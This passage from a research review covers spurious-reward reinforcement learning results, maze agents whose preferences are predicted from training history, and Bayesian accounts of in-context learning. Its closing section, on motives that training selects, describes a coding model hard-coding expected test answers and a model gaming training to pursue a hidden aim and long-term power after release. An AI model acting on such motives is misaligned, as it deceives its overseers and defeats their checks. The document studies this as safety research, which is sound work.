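Researchers have proposed several causes. Clipping the updates might favour the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. The model may also have seen the test problems before, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of them, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the model, since gains also appear outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies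 used different prompts, clipping rules and models. With Alice and Bob, the researchers knew the answer because they had written both characters.

### Surprising results that held for some models only

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, asked whether this and other striking claims about reinforcement learning hold beyond their original setting, usually a Qwen model doing mathematics. The claims are that a model can learn from random or incorrect rewards, from a single training example, from its wrong answers alone, or from a majority vote among its own answers.

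They suspected that the results depend on whether the model is already good at the task, which they measured by its pass@k (success within k attempts) before training. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. By this measure, Qwen was well matched to mathematics and Llama was not. Both were well matched to the Operation puzzles, but neither was well matched to SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of puzzle. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

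| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 60.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 69.2 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Majority vote on test questions | 62.1 | 41.2 | 55.6 | 83.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

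Correct rewards helped in every case, while the other methods mostly helped where the model was well matched to the task. Learning from wrong answers alone followed the same pattern. It raised Qwen's score to 68.7 per cent on MATH-500 but left it at 1.5 per cent on SynLogic. Learning from right answers alone raised its SynLogic score to 24.8 per cent.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped on Operation. When Wu and colleagues gave the models the first part of each Operation question, neither model ever reproduced the rest exactly. Contamination may still have contributed to Qwen's gains in mathematics, where the model often did reproduce the rest.

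Some results do not fit the pattern. Majority voting improved Llama's mathematics by 8.7 points, more than correct rewards did, and random rewards improved Qwen on SynLogic by the same amount. The comparison is also weak because it covers only two models. Only the Llama model had been trained to follow instructions, so some of Qwen's larger gains may come from learning how to present an answer. Rewarding Qwen only for the format of its answers raised its MATH-500 score to 55.3 per cent, nearly as high as random rewards did.

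Two kinds of reward may select different behaviour even when both raise accuracy. Correct rewards reduced the measured frequency of code in Qwen's mathematical reasoning from 89.1 to 12.4, while random rewards raised it to 94.2. A forecaster who saw only that accuracy rose in both cases would not know that code use had moved in opposite directions.

The Alice and Bob experiments all belong on the well-matched side. Each character could already answer its own questions before reinforcement learning began, so training only had to select between them. Qwen's score on SynLogic rose from 1.5 to 42.6 per cent. Either it already had a rare but competent way of solving the puzzles, or it learned one during training, in which case its components did not stay fixed. Training Alice and Bob into a model that can hardly solve the puzzles would test this. Reinforcement learning on A would then have to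 develop the skill as well as select the character, and Alice might start answering on B.

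## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

In the Alice and Bob experiments, the researchers decided in advance what each character would do. Brown and Young instead began with untrained networks and let preferences form during reinforcement learning. They measured what each agent preferred in situations it had never trained on, then tried to predict those preferences from the list of goals in its training.

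### One object in training, two in the test

Each agent moves through a maze, which it sees as an image. The maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every cell has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall, and the layout changes with every episode. During training, the maze contains one goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each move that doesn't reach it gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 moves if the agent hasn't reached the object.

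Each goal is a black, blue or red cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes twelve possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the image, so blue results should mirror red ones. Their first analysis used these 108 agents, 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage. Their second added 190 agents whose training also involved distractors, which are objects that earn no reward, for a total of 298.

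Each test maze held two objects. Adding green, circles and hollow diamonds to the list gives 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first or reached neither. No agent had earned a reward for a green object, a circle or a hollow diamond, though green distractors appeared in some training mazes. An agent trained without distractors had never seen two objects at once, so its reward did not determine which one it should choose.

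### Boltzmann choice and Elo scores

An agent in this position might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores could describe such an agent, because A would have to score higher than itself. Under Boltzmann choice, each object has one score, s, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The log odds of picking A over B are then s_A − s_B, so log odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If the agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. This constraint is strong because 24 scores have to account for 276 choices.

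Brown and Young estimated the scores with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Elo is Boltzmann choice in different units:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object with a lead of 100 points over another wins 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. The researchers entered "no object" as another competitor, with its score fixed at zero, to include the episodes in which an agent reached neither object. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. Then A beats both B and "no object" 75 per cent of the time, and B ties with "no object". A positive score means the agent is more likely to reach that object than to reach nothing.

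To test how well the scores describe the agents, the researchers divided each agent's 276 pairs into four parts, fitted the scores to three parts and used them to predict the fourth. Excluding near-ties, the predictions matched the agent's preference 89.73 per cent of the time on average. The researchers use this average to support their analysis of the first 108 agents, although it covers all 298.

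The preferences are therefore approximately coherent, which training did not guarantee. But the Elo scores come from the agent's choices in the test, so a forecaster who has only the training history can't use them. Coherence is also a weak condition, since an agent that always went to the object with more red pixels would meet it too.

### What the two-stage agents preferred

The researchers measured how much an agent favours a single feature by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black mattered least, probably because the maze walls are also black. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. How strongly an agent prefers a colour can therefore depend on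 the shape paired with it in training.

Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, along with crosses. This pattern held across the agents trained in two stages. Agents trained on a wider range of features also pursued more kinds of object. But on average, agents ignored most objects.

When two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences substantially, but order made little difference when the goals had no features in common.

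### Ten values and a simulated training run

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. The method gives each agent ten latent values, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and uses them in a small simulation of training. The values are "latent" because they are inferred rather than observed directly.

Write w for the ten latent values and φ for a list of ten zeros and ones that describes an object, with ones for its colour and its shape. The value of the object is

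v = φ · Sw,

where S is a ten-by-ten saliency matrix. If S is the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged, an object's value is just the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Larger numbers on the diagonal of S make a feature gain value faster. Numbers off the diagonal allow training on one feature to change the value of another, which the researchers call feature confusion. They saw this in the agents, some of which came to like or avoid features that had played no part in their training.

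Reaching neither object has a value of zero, so in a maze with one goal the chance of reaching it is p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). The simulated training raises

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second is an entropy bonus, which is largest when p is one half. Without the bonus, the value would rise forever. The size of τ therefore controls how reliably a fully trained agent pursues its goal.

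For each agent, the method starts all ten latent values at the same number, takes 100 gradient steps on the first goal, and then takes another 100 on the second goal if there is one. It then forecasts the agent's choices in the 276 tests. An outer round of fitting compares these forecasts with the observed choices and adjusts the 57 settings that all agents share. These are 55 entries in S (the researchers set the entries below the diagonal to zero), τ, and the starting value. An agent's latent values follow from its training history and the shared settings, and are not themselves fitted to its behaviour.

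### The projection formula

If there is no distractor, the result of each simulated stage has a closed form. The slope of J has three factors. Since the slope of the entropy h(p) is log((1 − p)/p), and the log odds of p are v,

∂J/∂p = 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p) = 1 − τv.

The slope of p with respect to v is p(1 − p). And since v = φ · Sw, the slope of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the three gives

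∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Write u for Sᵀφ. Every gradient step moves w along the direction u, and the movement stops when v = 1/τ, which acts as a target value. The final values must therefore have the form w_new = w_old + αu for some number α. The value of the goal can also be written as v = u · w, so reaching the target requires

u · w_old + α‖u‖² = 1/τ,

where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of u. Solving for α gives

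w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖u‖²] u.

Training moves the goal's value to its target, and u determines how the change is divided among the features. All the settings of w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface perpendicular to u. Training projects w onto this surface, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage projects the result onto a second surface.

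### Which goal wins

Suppose S is the identity, the starting value is zero and the target is 2 (so τ is 0.5), and an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross. The red cross starts at 0, so the gap of 2 divides equally between its two features, giving red 1 and cross 1. The black cross is then already worth 1 because of its shape. The remaining gap of 1 also divides equally, which leaves black at 0.5 and cross at 1.5.

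| Stage | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

After both stages, the agent values the red cross at 2.5 and the black cross at 2, so it should prefer the red cross, the goal it trained on first. Under Boltzmann choice, it should reach the red cross in 62 per cent of the episodes in which it reaches an object. The second stage raised the value of the red cross even though the red cross never appeared in that stage. If the training order is reversed, the agent should prefer the black cross by the same margin.

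The published settings are less symmetrical but lead to the same conclusion. The fitted τ is 0.698, for a target of 1.43, and the starting value is −0.372. With these values and the fitted matrix, the formula gives the red cross 65 per cent of choices if it came first, and the black cross 58 per cent if it came first. The black cross has a smaller advantage because black is such a weak feature.

A black plus and a red cross share no features. With the identity matrix, an agent trained on both goals ends with all four features at 1, whichever goal came first. This agrees with the observation that training order matters mainly when goals share features.

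The formula also reproduces the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond. Starting from zero, the fitted matrix attributes about two-thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44 per cent of a red diamond's. It also implies that training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, while training on crosses makes rings less attractive. Brown and Young therefore interpret SSᵀ, the matrix multiplied by its own transpose, as a measure of how similar two objects are for the network.

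In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a similar rule, that animals learn about a cue only to the extent that the outcome surprises them. One consequence is blocking. According to *Attention as Conditioning* (2025), error-correcting rules in general imply that once cue A predicts an outcome, further training on A and B together should leave B with no strength of its own. In the maze model, an agent that already valued crosses at 2 would learn nothing about black from a black cross. Blocking was only partial in the worked example because half of the credit had gone to red in the first stage. In simulations of conditioning, *PALMS* (2026) found that making the blocked cue more salient appeared to reduce blocking. If black received three times as much of each update as cross did, it would gain 0.75 of the gap in the worked example instead of 0.5.

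The target in the model is a ceiling as well as a goal, which looks artificial. A third training stage on the red cross would reduce the cross's value from 2.5 to 2, but rewarding a real agent for reaching the cross gives it no reason to pursue the cross less. None of the agents trained for more than two stages, so the experiments could not test for this problem.

The projection formula does not cover training with distractors, where the simulated agent can choose the wrong object, but the simulation does. Training then raises the values of the goal's features and lowers those of the distractor's, so the value of a feature that both objects share changes by the difference. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a black cross, and all values start at zero. With the identity matrix, the first step raises red twice as much as cross and lowers black by as much as it raises cross.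 The red cross gains value, while the black cross stays at zero. Colour gets more of the credit because the shared shape no longer helps the agent find the reward.

### Tests on new kinds of training history

Brown and Young compared the full model with four variants. The first treats both stages as simultaneous. The second uses only the last stage. The third removes feature confusion by keeping only the diagonal of S. The fourth also removes feature confusion, but assigns values to combinations of features as well as to single features. The table shows the average KL divergence between observed and predicted outcomes, where lower is better.

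| Model | Agents held out at random | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Both stages at once | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Feature combinations | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

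The last two columns are the hard tests because the fitting data contained no histories of either kind. The model did about as well on agents trained with distractors as on agents held out at random, but less well on agents with two-stage histories.

Remembering the first stage clearly matters, but the evidence that order matters is weaker. On agents held out at random, the version that ignores order came within 0.002 of the full model, a gap smaller than the standard error of 0.003. The researchers conclude that order effects are real but explain a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet capture them fully.

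Fitting the models on one-stage histories and testing them on two-stage histories gives the better comparison. The full model, the version that ignores order and the version that remembers only the last stage are identical on one-stage histories, so fitting should give them practically the same 57 settings. Their scores on two-stage histories therefore differ because of how they combine the stages. In this test, the full model's lead over the version that ignores order grows to 0.017.

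The design also keeps order effects small. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 trained on goals with no common feature and 8 trained on the same goal twice. The other 40 had goals that shared one feature, and most of their test pairs involved other objects. Even where order determines which object an agent chooses more often, it may not affect the score much. In the worked example, a model that ignored order would value both crosses at 2 and predict an even split. If the true split is 62 to 38, that forecast loses only 0.03.

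Fitting separate feature values to each agent's own choices takes 2,980 numbers and lowers the loss to 0.125, the best a model that adds up feature values can do. The full model reaches 0.151 with 57 numbers, achieving 89 per cent of the possible improvement over equal probabilities for such a model. Giving each agent a separate value for each of the 24 objects lowers the loss to 0.092, so adding up features raises the loss about as much as predicting the values from training does. The variant with feature combinations should have reduced the increase from adding up features, but it lacked feature confusion, so it wasn't a clean test. Sampling error over 100 episodes explains only about 0.01 of the remaining 0.092. The rest suggests that the agents depart from Boltzmann choice when reaching neither object counts as an option.

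The model's directional accuracy is 87.71 per cent, which is surprisingly close to the 89.73 per cent for Elo scores given that the model does not use the agent's own choices. A fairer comparison removes the outcome "neither" and rescales the other two rates to add up to 1, which is closer to what the Elo test measured. The model's accuracy then falls to 79.03 per cent. One likely reason is that rescaling magnifies small differences. An agent that reaches one object three times and the other once in 100 episodes shows almost no preference, but its rescaled rates are 75 and 25 per cent. The model seems to be better at predicting which objects an agent will pursue at all than at ranking objects the agent mostly ignores.

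### What changed in the tests and what did not

All these tests changed the training history and kept the test mazes the same. The model was fitted and scored on the same 276 pairs, though with different agents. It could predict an agent's response to green circles partly because the fitting data showed how other agents had responded to them. The matrix would have no entry for a triangle. The model's success therefore supports predictions about new combinations of familiar training stages, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar features.

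Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of task. They expect the preference for shape over colour to come from their convolutional network, a type that earlier researchers had found to favour shape. The 57 settings would probably need refitting for a different network, and might need it for a different algorithm. In language models, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that different preference-training methods could change a model's values in different ways even with the same synthetic data.

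Each agent was also trained only once. Many agents have closely related histories, so the general patterns don't depend on a few lucky runs. But if a single agent behaves unexpectedly, nobody can tell whether its history or chance was responsible. In Geodesic's toy simulations of reinforcement learning, chance early in a run could decide between equally rewarded behaviours. Results from language models suggest that chance matters less than architecture. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), a measure of how often a model stops after being told that it is wrong rose by 11.1 to 12.5 in three runs of a Llama model with different random seeds, but by only 1.9 in a Qwen model.

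The assumption that values add up suits objects made from one colour and one shape. It would fail for an agent that liked red crosses but neither red objects nor crosses in general. Brown and Young suggest that other versions of their model could draw on theories of animal learning that treat a combination of cues as a separate unit.

A model fitted only to an agent's choices will also miss some of what happens inside its network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a simple grid-world agent by measuring how its internal state responded to small changes in the training objective. They argue that these measurements reveal stages of development that nobody could detect from the agent's policy alone. If such a hidden change affects what the agent learns next, two agents with the same ten values could respond differently to the same second stage of training.

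### From mazes to language models

The two researchers present the maze work as a first example of a larger programme called developmental cognitive interpretability. It describes a system in terms of goals, beliefs and motives, treats these as hidden variables, and models how each stage of training changes them. The aim is to predict how a system will behave in situations where nobody can safely test it. Different motives can produce the same behaviour, so the researchers hope that knowing a system's training history will help to tell them apart.

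The programme depends on four assumptions. The first is that behaviour outside training has some structure, and the second is that a few interpretable variables can capture it. The third is that information about training is enough to predict how those variables change, without any measurements of the finished system. The fourth is that rules fitted on some systems also hold for similar systems with new training histories. In the maze, the results support all four. For language models, the researchers think there is some evidence for the first two, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly demonstrated the last two. They say their main uncertainty is whether the approach scales to language models.

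The evidence for coherent values in language models is mixed. *Do Models Have Coherent Values?* presents models with many forced choices and looks for cycles, such as preferring A to B and B to an improved version of A. It concludes that the models are still some way from fully coherent. Some incoherence need not make a forecast fail, since the maze agents were not fully coherent either.

*Geometry of Values* (2026) casts more doubt on simple addition. It fine-tuned small Llama models to prefer one value over another, and could reverse a learned preference by arithmetic on the parameter changes. But when it combined separately learned preferences to test whether A over B and B over C would produce A over C, the results were close to random. This does not refute latent policy gradients, which add up values inferred from behaviour rather than parameter changes. It does show that preferences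 which are easy to train one at a time may not combine by simple addition.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to make a particular choice also changes a more general internal measure of value. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 language models to pick one preferred word from a list. The measure rose for that word, although the training did not use it, and the increase extended to ordinary sentences. Training ten other models to avoid a word had a weaker effect. The avoided word had the lowest value among the options 21.9 per cent of the time before training and 27.3 per cent afterwards.

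The maze researchers are now applying latent policy gradients to simple forms of character training, which trains a language model to show chosen traits. They plan to measure the results by making the model choose between values, and they hope to learn which traits strengthen or weaken together. No test of the method on language models seems to have appeared yet. Since the programme was announced, Young has posted about other experiments, including one that trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a specially marked mode.

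Researchers could run a similar test on language models by fitting the shared settings to models trained on one trait, then predicting the choices of models trained on two. This would be harder to set up than the maze test. The maze agents all began as untrained networks, so it was reasonable to assume the same starting value for every feature. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before anyone trains its character, so researchers would have to measure where each value starts. They would also have to choose the features. Ten colours and shapes cover every difference between objects in the maze, but no such list exists for a language model's values.

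## Bayesian models of how a network uses its context

The models so far describe how training changes a policy. A language model's behaviour can also change within a single prompt, while its parameters stay fixed. If a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate that word. Getting better at a task by using examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. A common idealisation treats the model as a Bayesian predictor, which has several hypotheses about where the examples come from and weighs each one by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the examples.

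### One update

Suppose that a network has trained on sequences of balls drawn from two urns. Urn A is 80 per cent red and urn B is 40 per cent red, the other balls are blue, and each urn supplied half of the sequences. The prompt now shows red, red, blue. A Bayesian predictor multiplies each urn's prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of drawing those balls from that urn:

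- A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064
- B: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048

Dividing by the total gives posterior probabilities of 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B. The chance that the next ball is red is therefore 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4, or 0.63. Each red ball doubles the odds of A over B and each blue ball divides them by three, so the order of the balls makes no difference. The posterior probabilities serve as weights that change with the context, whereas the weights of a mixture policy change only with training.

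The predictor is limited to the hypotheses it starts with. After 2 red balls and 18 blue ones, it assigns almost all its probability to urn B but still gives red a probability of 0.40. A predictor that starts with every possible proportion of red equally likely does better. It gives red a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of red balls among the n seen.

| Balls in the prompt | Prior on the two training urns | Prior on all urns |
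|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 red, 1 blue | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 red, 18 blue | 0.40 | 0.14 |

### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorising and generalising predictors. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three kinds of task. In the first, the network predicts balls drawn from urns. In the second, linear regression, it sees inputs and outputs of an unknown linear function and predicts the next output. In the third, classification, it labels a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the prompt. They varied the number of different tasks in training from 4 to 4,096.

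Networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network started close to the generalising predictor and moved towards the memorising one as training went on, so it got worse at new tasks.

To predict these changes, the researchers model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The log odds of the memorising predictor's weight are

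η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK, where ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training sequences. The researchers estimate K_M and K_G, the complexities of the two predictors, by compressing each one's code and data. The free parameters are α, which makes later training count for less, β, which sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ, which scales the benefit of a better fit.

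Early in training the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor, which doesn't have to store a table of urns. The fit term grows with N and can eventually outweigh it. The two predictors have equal weight when

N = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, halving ΔL would quadruple the crossover time. Adding urns makes the table larger and the advantage of memorising smaller, so the crossover time should grow faster than the number of urns, and it did.

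The researchers fitted the three parameters separately for each of 72 set-ups, which differed in task, task dimension, prompt length and network width. Each set-up had 11 training runs. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of the combinations of training steps and number of tasks, and held out the other 20 per cent. The average R² was 0.97 for regression, the model's predictions agreed with the network's 92 per cent of the time in classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. The fitted weights also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with a direct measure of which predictor the network was closer to.

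This is impressive for three parameters, but the held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the test is closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. Longer runs, of up to 10 million steps, were harder to predict. In the last two observed crossovers, the network moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted. The complexity measure also failed in three classification set-ups, where the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five.

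The model has so far been scored only on sequences from training tasks, and it may predict less well on others because its outer weights depend on training alone. A full Bayesian would also revise them using the prompt. Suppose that training leaves the memorising predictor with a weight of 0.7. For the prompt with 2 red and 18 blue balls, the formula then gives red a probability of 0.32. But that prompt is 31 times as likely under the generalising predictor, so a full Bayesian would cut the memorising weight to 0.07 and give red a probability of 0.15. Tests on new urns could show whether fixed or revised weights describe the networks better.

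Two predictors may also be too few. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a network that settled on a hybrid of memorised knowledge and learning from the prompt. In that network, one strategy could help another emerge, whereas the formula assumes that strategies only compete.

### Networks that outgrow their training tasks

In an earlier study, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) interpreted the generalising behaviour as evidence against the Bayesian account. They trained transformers on regression problems with eight coefficients and up to 16 examples per prompt. They compared the outputs with the Bayesian answer for a prior confined to the training tasks and with ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling the coefficients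 towards zero.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks performed like the Bayesian formula and did badly on new tasks. More sequences per task brought the networks closer to the Bayesian formula below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. Networks above the threshold solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does, but as a result their errors on the training tasks were slightly larger than they could have been.

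This result rules out the assumed prior, but the network could still be Bayesian with a different one. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer if the coefficients come from a normal distribution, as they did when the researchers generated the tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues add that a learner which penalises complexity can rationally prefer this broader prior even if it is somewhat less accurate in training. But if researchers may choose the prior after seeing the outputs, they can call almost any coherent predictor Bayesian. An independent measure of complexity limits that freedom, although the fivefold correction restores some of it.

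The two teams also disagree about what happens with more training. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold kept approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that such networks also approach the memorising predictor, and do so faster, so they may eventually lose the ability to solve new tasks. However, their examples had 256 and 512 tasks, far below the threshold in the earlier study. The two studies used different networks and noise levels, so this comparison doesn't settle the disagreement.

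### Prompts and interventions together

Large language models have no known list of training tasks, so researchers have to infer the prior from behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did this while changing behaviour in two ways. They put up to 128 examples of a persona's answers in the prompt, and they steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They computed the vector as the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

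They predict the log odds of an answer that fits the persona with

log odds = b + a m + γ N^(1−α),

where b is the model's initial leaning, m is the strength of steering and N is now the number of examples. On their interpretation, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence.

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before it has an even chance of answering in character. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces this to 9. With no examples, the same steering only raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.05, but with 16 examples it raises it from 0.50 to 0.73. A small intervention can therefore change behaviour much more near the crossover than far from it.

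The researchers fitted the four parameters to average behaviour and tested them on steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average across five personas. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. The formula failed when steering was very strong, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The tests used personas already included in the fit, so a forecaster would still need data on a new persona to fit its parameters.

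The results support the claim that prompts and steering add up in log odds, but they are weaker evidence for Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would count each one equally, which makes α zero. In the example above, 4 examples would then be enough, instead of 16. Fitting α to the data lets the model match the network's departure from equal counting. Any other theory in which the two influences add up this way would predict the same curve.

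### Functions outside the training mixture

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested networks on functions left out of their training. They first trained a transformer on a mixture of two families of linear functions, one using all 20 inputs and the other only 2. It did almost as well on each family as networks trained on that family alone, so having to identify the family from the prompt barely reduced its performance.

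They then trained a network on straight lines and sinusoids. It predicted both well, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a sinusoid in which both parts contributed substantially. This failure shows only that the prior did not extend to sums. The examples contained no noise, so enough of them would rule out every line and every sinusoid, and Bayes' rule makes no prediction once every hypothesis has probability zero. The researchers found similar results with noise, where a Bayesian answer does exist, but they didn't compare the network's output with it.

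Rare sinusoids are harder for the Bayesian account to explain. About 100 of a billion training sequences had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, and the network's predictions broke down as frequencies became this rare. A Bayesian whose prior matched the training distribution would at first give such a sinusoid a very low probability, but clean examples in the context would soon outweigh that prior. The network therefore wasn't Bayesian with respect to its training distribution. It could still be Bayesian with a prior that leaves out the rarest cases, which is plausible after so few training examples of them.

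### Tests that need no prior

If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy certain conditions whatever its prior. One is the martingale property, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* It says that data a predictor generates itself should not change its predictions on average. In the urn example, the first ball is red with probability 0.60. If the predictor generates a red ball, its probability that the next ball is red rises to 0.67, and if it generates a blue one, the probability falls to 0.50. The average is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50, which is again 0.60.

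Falck and colleagues had Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue simple synthetic datasets and looked for drift that Bayesian predictions should not show. They report drift in all four models over longer continuations, but not over short ones. A model that ignored its prompt would also pass this test, since it would behave like a Bayesian already certain of one hypothesis. They therefore checked whether uncertainty shrinks with more data, as it should for a Bayesian, and found departures there too.

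These failures count against the Bayesian form because no prior over order-free hypotheses can fix them. The model's behaviour could still be coherent if it treats order as informative, as it usually is in text, but the model would then be the wrong predictor for data where order is irrelevant, such as results from patients in a clinical trial. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids assuming that order is irrelevant by applying a martingale condition to a model's successive answers to one question.

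*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects rule out exact equivalence to Bayesian inference, but proposes using KL divergence to measure how far predictions are from a Bayesian reference. If reordering a prompt moved a prediction from 0.60 to 0.63, the model would fail an exact test of order invariance, but the divergence between the two predictions would be only 0.002. A forecaster could ignore an error that small unless it kept growing.

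Other tests check whether the probabilities a model assigns before and after it sees evidence follow Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families, with no further training after pre-training, and found that larger and more capable models updated more coherently, though not necessarily in full agreement with the rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, conclude that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on a prompt. They tested whether a model's beliefs are consistent with one another and whether it can recover an externally calculated posterior. Inconsistent beliefs count against the Bayesian form, but a model may miss the external posterior only because it started from a different prior.

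Training can make a model more consistent, at least on one task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained models to choose flights for users whose preferences they had to infer. The beliefs decoded from the fine-tuned models' activations didn't depend on the order of the evidence. The researchers examined the activations because a model can make the same choices as a Bayesian while holding incorrect beliefs.

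## Inferring a model's motives from what training selects

Two systems can also make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose a coding model learns to pass tests by writing the expected answers directly into its program. It might do this to earn reward, to get through training so that it can pursue another aim later, or out of habit when it sees a test file. Its behaviour in training would look the same in each case, but it could behave very differently after release.

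In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to help predict which motives a trained system will have. Their main claim is that a motive persists to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the motive selected. The mixture model is a special case in which the motives are fixed policies and selection depends only on reward.

### Three motives that score alike

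Mallen and Shlegeris reason about cognitive patterns, as Geodesic does in its third toy model. They draw a causal graph of what those actions can lead to. One possible result is that training strengthens the pattern behind an action, which gives the pattern influence over the system's behaviour after release. The central part of the graph simplifies to a chain:

action → apparent success at the task → reward → influence after release → long-term power

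A forecaster then looks for the patterns whose actions in training would do most to bring about their own influence after release. Patterns can do this by aiming at different steps in the causal chain from those actions to that influence.

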